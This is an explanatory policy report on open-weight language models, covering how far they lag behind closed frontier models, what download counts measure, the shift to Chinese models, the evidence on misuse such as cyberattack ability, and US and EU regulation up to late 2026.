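- Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need separate permission from Meta.
- Users must not apply the model to warfare, espionage, weapons development or the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things.

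The licence for Llama 3.1 405B permits training other models on its outputs, so a company that can't run it for all its customers can rent it for a few days, collect its answers and train a small model on them.

Governments have also taken an interest in Llama. In October 2024, India's ministry for skills training announced that it would work with Meta on a Llama-based chatbot for Skill India Digital, a public website that offers training courses. With open weights, a ministry can choose who hosts such a service, keep citizens' questions on servers in the country and adapt the model to local languages. The announcement does not show how many people use the service. Mozilla describes public projects elsewhere that built their own models. In one, a Swiss consortium trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

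In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an old Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military use. Meta's licence forbids this, but Meta cannot see what people do with private copies. If someone breaks the licence, Meta can terminate it and demand that they delete the model, but these measures have little force against a foreign military. Özcan and colleagues describe the military use as alleged and cite the case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

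The case is weaker evidence of how GPT-4-level ability spread. Even the largest Llama 2 model was no better than GPT-3.5, and by mid-2024 Chinese researchers could download Qwen2 72B, a much stronger Chinese model.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long frontier performance takes to reach home computers. It found that open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier on four measures. The table shows the lags for the best small models of the time, calculated from Epoch AI's list of scores.

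| Measure | Best small model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG, South Korea) | 74 | o1, 75 | 222 days |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 82 | o1, 84 | 222 days |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Qwen3 30B (July 2025) | 53 | o3-mini, 55 | 180 days |
| Arena rating | Qwen3 30B (July 2025) | 1,382 | o1, 1,398 | 236 days |

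The same list suggests that open-weight models took about a year to match GPT-4 (June 2023). Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, passed it on GPQA Diamond after 314 days. Google's Gemma 2 27B passed its Arena rating after 376 days, a month before Meta released its 405B model. But Gemma still trailed the original GPT-4 in general knowledge.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Compression could also lengthen the lag. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB at 16 bits, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so people at home have to run a compressed version, which may score slightly lower than the published results.

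A year later, in September 2026, small models were still well behind large ones. Mozilla put the best model that runs on one server 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on a single chip 23 points below it.

### What download counts measure

Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because nobody can track the copies on private computers. The most common substitute is the number of downloads from Hugging Face. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models, mostly from the main developers. By May 2026, Llama 3.1 405B had 20.6 million downloads as a base model and 3.9 million as an instruct model. The 8B instruct model had 152.4 million.

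The 20.6 million downloads counted for the 405B base model can't all be complete copies, which at 810 GB each would total about 17 billion gigabytes. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated tests that load the same model repeatedly. These tests inflate the counts for small models most.

The download count also misses a lot of use. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, cloud providers keep their own copies, and many people in China download from other sites, such as ModelScope.

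Longpre and colleagues reduced noise in the data by counting at most one download per user per day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. In their data, the average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million. At least half of the downloads were of models far too small to compete with GPT-4, many of them built for tasks such as sorting text or generating images. A rise in total downloads is therefore weak evidence that frontier-level capability has spread.

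### Traffic and surveys

Hosting platforms record actual use, and the best-known public data come from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many models and hosts. In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models by tokens processed were open-weight, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek also overtook Google in text requests that month, ending Google's 51-week lead.

OpenRouter's data covers only part of the market. It leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run a model on their own servers. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use the data because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and models and attracts traffic for models that are hard to get elsewhere.

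Surveys can reach people whom the platforms miss. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with 50% using both. Together these shares account for all respondents, so they describe only developers who already work with AI. The survey also counted individual developers, who may use open models at companies that don't depend on them.

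Open models made it into finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Large companies were more likely than small ones to get closed models to that stage, but company size made little difference for open models. When Mozilla asked developers about obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of computing and 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, while only 17% said the models were not good enough.

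### From American to Chinese models

Almost every count shows Chinese developers overtaking American ones in 2025, but the size of their lead depends on the method.

| What the source counts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| Downloads of all kinds of new models, without repeats | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
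| Downloads of popular new models, probably with repeats | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |

The first row comes from Lambert and Brand, who assign each model to the country of its developer's headquarters. The second comes from Longpre and colleagues, whose shares are lower because they include image, speech and other models and assign many developers to no country. If a volunteer group compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, downloads of that version count as "international". Hugging Face (2026) likewise says that individuals and groups without a clear location account for about half of all downloads.

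The Decoder's *China wins the open model race and the price to pay goes beyond economics* attributes the figures in the third row to the same study by Longpre and colleagues. Those figures imply a total of about 6.1 billion downloads, but the study counted 2.2 billion over five years. The Decoder probably used the study's public dashboard, which cannot remove repeats. Just Security gives a similar Chinese share, 41% over the past year.

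In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models took the lead that summer, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to the American models' 723 million. On OpenRouter, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August. The OpenRouter data include only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made the list.

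Developers also switched to Chinese models as starting points for their own. Llama's share of new adapted models peaked at 44% in August 2024, just after the release of Llama 3.1, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. This count relies on developers to name the model they started from, and Lambert and Brand found that spam had distorted at least one month's figures.

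Quality explains part of the shift. The best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one on the Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and Llama 4 disappointed many users the following April. But most of Alibaba's downloads came from small models. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. DeepSeek had the largest share among models with more than 250 billion parameters, at 47%.

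To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

One way to measure a model's adoption is to divide its downloads in a set period after release by the tenth-highest such count in its size class. By this measure, one of the most successful recent releases is from an American company, OpenAI, which returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models. After 180 days, the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class.

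## What a short lag means for misuse and for policy

Some language model abilities, such as finding security flaws in software, help both criminals and the people who defend against them. While only closed models have such an ability, their developers can watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone with the hardware can use the ability unsupervised. The lag is how long governments and companies have to prepare.

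### The lag as time to prepare

In a passage of its November 2024 report that Time quoted, Epoch AI wrote that the lag "provides a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities" before open models have them too. Pilz and colleagues had similarly argued that the companies with the largest budgets usually discover a dangerous ability first, so they should test for it and share what they find. The window matters because nobody can recall weights that others have copied, and users can remove the developer's safeguards.

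A government can still restrict access to a model while its weights are closed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide. Meta could not have done that with Llama 3.1 405B, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model on their own hardware.

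Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, told Time that the problem for regulators depends on the size of the gap between closed and open models. If the gap widens, dangerous abilities will appear in closed models well before they appear in models anyone can download, and governments can concentrate on the few companies that run the closed models. If it narrows, governments have to consider whether and how to regulate the development of open models, which no central organisation controls.

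The time available for preparation is not the same as the lag:

time to prepare = lag + testing before the closed model's release − time needed to recognise the danger

Suppose government testers get access to a closed model one month before its release and need two months to establish what it can do. They finish one month after release, so if open-weight models lag by four months, defenders have three months left. Defenders would have had 15 months with the original GPT-4, which open-weight developers took 16 months to pass, and about six weeks with GPT-4o, which Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days. Nobody knows in advance how long the lag will be.

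In 2026, American companies deliberately used the lag to strengthen defences. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected defenders first. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the company used the model to find and fix flaws in its browser. *A year to fix security*, a post on the personal blog jyn.dev, reports that two programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, did similar work with companies, governments and charities before open models gained the same ability. Defenders had about five months. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

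The danger a model poses depends on what it can do, so a short lag is not dangerous in itself. A model one week behind a harmless frontier is harmless, but if the frontier was already dangerous two years ago, even a model that trails by two years could be dangerous. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, therefore argues that the US should judge Chinese models by their capabilities as well as by how far behind they are.

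### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for deciding whether a release makes the world more dangerous. It is not enough to show that someone could misuse the model, because people can misuse search engines and closed models too. What counts is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to those existing tools. They assess it in six steps:

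1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with this list and found that most had covered only some of the steps. They judged the research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons insufficient to establish the marginal risk. The evidence was stronger for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

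By this test, a short lag can count in favour of release. If GPT-4o already has an ability, and people can get around its safeguards, an open-weight model that matches it 71 days later adds little new ability. But it removes the developer's power to monitor and ban users, a loss that Kapoor and colleagues list among the distinctive properties of open models.

How much risk a model appears to add also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of carrying out some attack, and each of five successive models raises that chance by four percentage points. A regulator who compares each model with the previous one, and tolerates any increase below five points, will approve all five, even though together they triple the chance to 30%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without language models, avoids this problem.

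### Meta's experiments with Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two Meta studies that used such a baseline. In the first, 62 volunteers from within the company, half experienced in offensive security and half novices, attempted two simulated hacking challenges of similar difficulty. They had only the internet for the first challenge, and also had Llama 3.1 405B for the second. Neither the experienced volunteers nor the novices got significantly further with the model than without it.

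The order of the challenges should have favoured the model, since the volunteers had already practised by the time they used it. However, the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. With n people who each attempt both challenges, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about

2.8 / √n

standard deviations of the change in score. For a group of 31, that is half a standard deviation. A smaller improvement would probably have gone unnoticed among the novices, who have the most to gain from help.

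In the second study, teams of two spent six hours writing plans for a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant subjects and others had a moderate amount. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had a Llama 3 model with search, scientific papers and other software tools. Specialists then scored the plans. The teams with Llama did not do significantly better than those without it, with either the 70B or the 405B model and in either the chemical or the biological scenario. Meta concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would make such attacks more likely.

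These studies are better evidence than a list of harmful questions that a model will answer, because they include a comparison group that worked without the model. They still leave room for doubt, because Meta had an interest in the result and making a working weapon takes much more than a written plan. A model that doesn't improve the plan might still help someone solve practical problems later, and a model that does improve it might not. The studies also tested the models as they were in 2024, but people who have the weights can train them further and connect them to better tools.

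A year later, Özcan and colleagues wrote that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, because abilities were advancing quickly and few people were systematically looking for dangerous ones before release.

### Software flaws in 2026

Meta's reassuring result on hacking does not apply to the open-weight models of 2026. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and each attack required only one click from the victim.

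Anthropic had earlier run a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Together, the results show that an ability Anthropic had withheld from general release became available to download within months. They don't show which model is better, because Epoch AI counted releases and Anthropic counted fixes. Anthropic says this kind of work used to depend on scarce experts, which suggests that making the ability downloadable adds substantial risk beyond that posed by the tools most people had before.

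The finding also points to a weakness in the preparation argument. Defenders can use a closed model to find flaws before open-weight models catch up, but a fix protects people only once they install it. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after it ships a fix. This precaution helps less if a model can work from the fix itself, so getting updates to users faster probably matters more than keeping the reports secret.

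The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using an open-source Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open-weight models, but not that the attacker would have failed with a closed model or with no model, which is the comparison Kapoor and colleagues ask for.

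### The case for publishing weights

On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that made a partly commercial case for open models. He argued that organisations want to train models on their own data, keep that data private and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its terms. He wrote that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own hardware for about half the cost of using GPT-4o. He also argued that Meta did not need to sell access to its models and wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's for its phone apps.

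Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer. He used a version of the marginal-risk test, asking whether a model helps people do harm beyond what they could quickly find through a search engine. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he reasoned, governments and large companies can use their greater computing power to stop small groups from deliberately misusing them. He thought that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights, and would mainly disadvantage the US and its allies.

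Greater computing power helps defenders find flaws and block attacks, but they have to protect every system and deliver every repair, while an attacker needs only one opening, as the Firefox result illustrates. The argument about theft is also incomplete, because the risk of theft is as much a reason for better security as for publication. Stolen weights would go to one government, which might guard them closely, but published weights are available to everyone, including the Chinese military-linked researchers who adapted an older Llama model.

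Zuckerberg's further claim, that outsiders make open systems safer by examining them, has some support. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Time that researchers could examine the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 for bias and copyright violations. They can't do the same for Llama because Meta withheld its training data, but they can run their own safety tests on it without asking Meta.

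Zuckerberg became more cautious as models improved. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

### Rules from 2024 and 2025

A week after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study required by President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act. This included tracking the gap between closed and open models, since tests of closed models can give early warning of what open ones will soon do. President Trump revoked Biden's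 order in January 2025.

The European Union chose a fixed threshold instead. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but above this threshold they have the same duties as closed developers, which include testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

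The table sets GPT-4 and three models that caught up with it against this threshold, together with their ECI scores.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold | ECI (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 | 128.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 125.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 | 129.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 132.3 |

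The two models below the threshold have the highest scores. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, so the Act can still cover such models. But the Commission has to notice them first, and by then the weights may already be public.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, and emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand. Mistral committed to the code and Meta declined to sign it. Özcan and colleagues see a wider problem in such differences, because one company may release a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose common tests to determine how openly a developer may release each model.

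A third rule depended directly on the gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time put the weights of closed models under export control. It exempted published weights, and also any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight one. The limit was therefore:

threshold = max(10²⁶ FLOP, training compute of the largest open-weight model)

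The reasoning was that guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download its equal. An open-weight developer would have needed 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B to raise the threshold above 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, each larger open release would have exempted more closed models from the controls. But the formula was based on compute rather than ability, so DeepSeek-V3 would not have raised the threshold.

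*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open AI development outside the controls. But removing the exemption would have meant controlling information that was already public, and it would not have removed the copies already abroad. The rule, which also restricted chip exports, never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it because it would burden American companies and harm relations with other countries.

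### The American debate of 2026

The Trump administration favoured open weights at first. In 2025 officials considered several measures against Chinese models, including an executive order that would have made American hosts liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these measures, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

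The debate resumed after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which came close to the best American models in several areas at a much lower price. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed them, arguing that open models speed up innovation and help defenders. Both groups had money at stake. Restrictions would remove cheap competitors to OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open one.

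American and British testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so the government's evidence did not suggest an emergency. That week the White House defended open weights but criticized distillation, accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. After the protests from Silicon Valley, it turned to making American open models more competitive.

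In early August the administration also left open models out of its voluntary programme for testing advanced models. The programme gives the government 30 days to examine a closed model before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This gives an extra month to prepare for closed models, but no extra time for open-weight models that reach the frontier themselves. Just over a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that officials planned to add open models once they reached the frontier. A lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a programme based on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models.

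On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the model scored 84.5%, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest models for such work. A two-week delay allows time to test a model, but hardly enough to repair many of the flaws it finds.

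The House Homeland Security Committee drew a stronger conclusion in November, in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It said that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its own comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview gives a lag of five months, only slightly shorter, and Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The committee's case is more convincing if models are judged by absolute ability, as CNAS recommends, because a downloadable model that can do what Mythos Preview did is a problem whether it takes five months to arrive or seven.

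Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that models which fail a safety review should be illegal. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because attackers abroad could still download the weights. The article compares this to a familiar argument against gun control. Peng's objection is stronger for small models than for large ones such as Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB even at four bits each, more than a server with eight H200 chips can hold. A ban on hosting Kimi K3 would keep it from most Americans, though not from a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group.

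Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control, with the same rules for American and Chinese models. That would give Chinese developers a reason to test before publishing. Any American system for licensing weights could also be challenged in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and advises lawmakers to include protections for speech either way.

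*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, and was relying instead on technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American alternatives. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committee's first recommendation was also to build an American alternative, because it found that American companies could not get a comparable open model at the same price at home. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in every sector benefit from their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access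 to open-weight AI models*).
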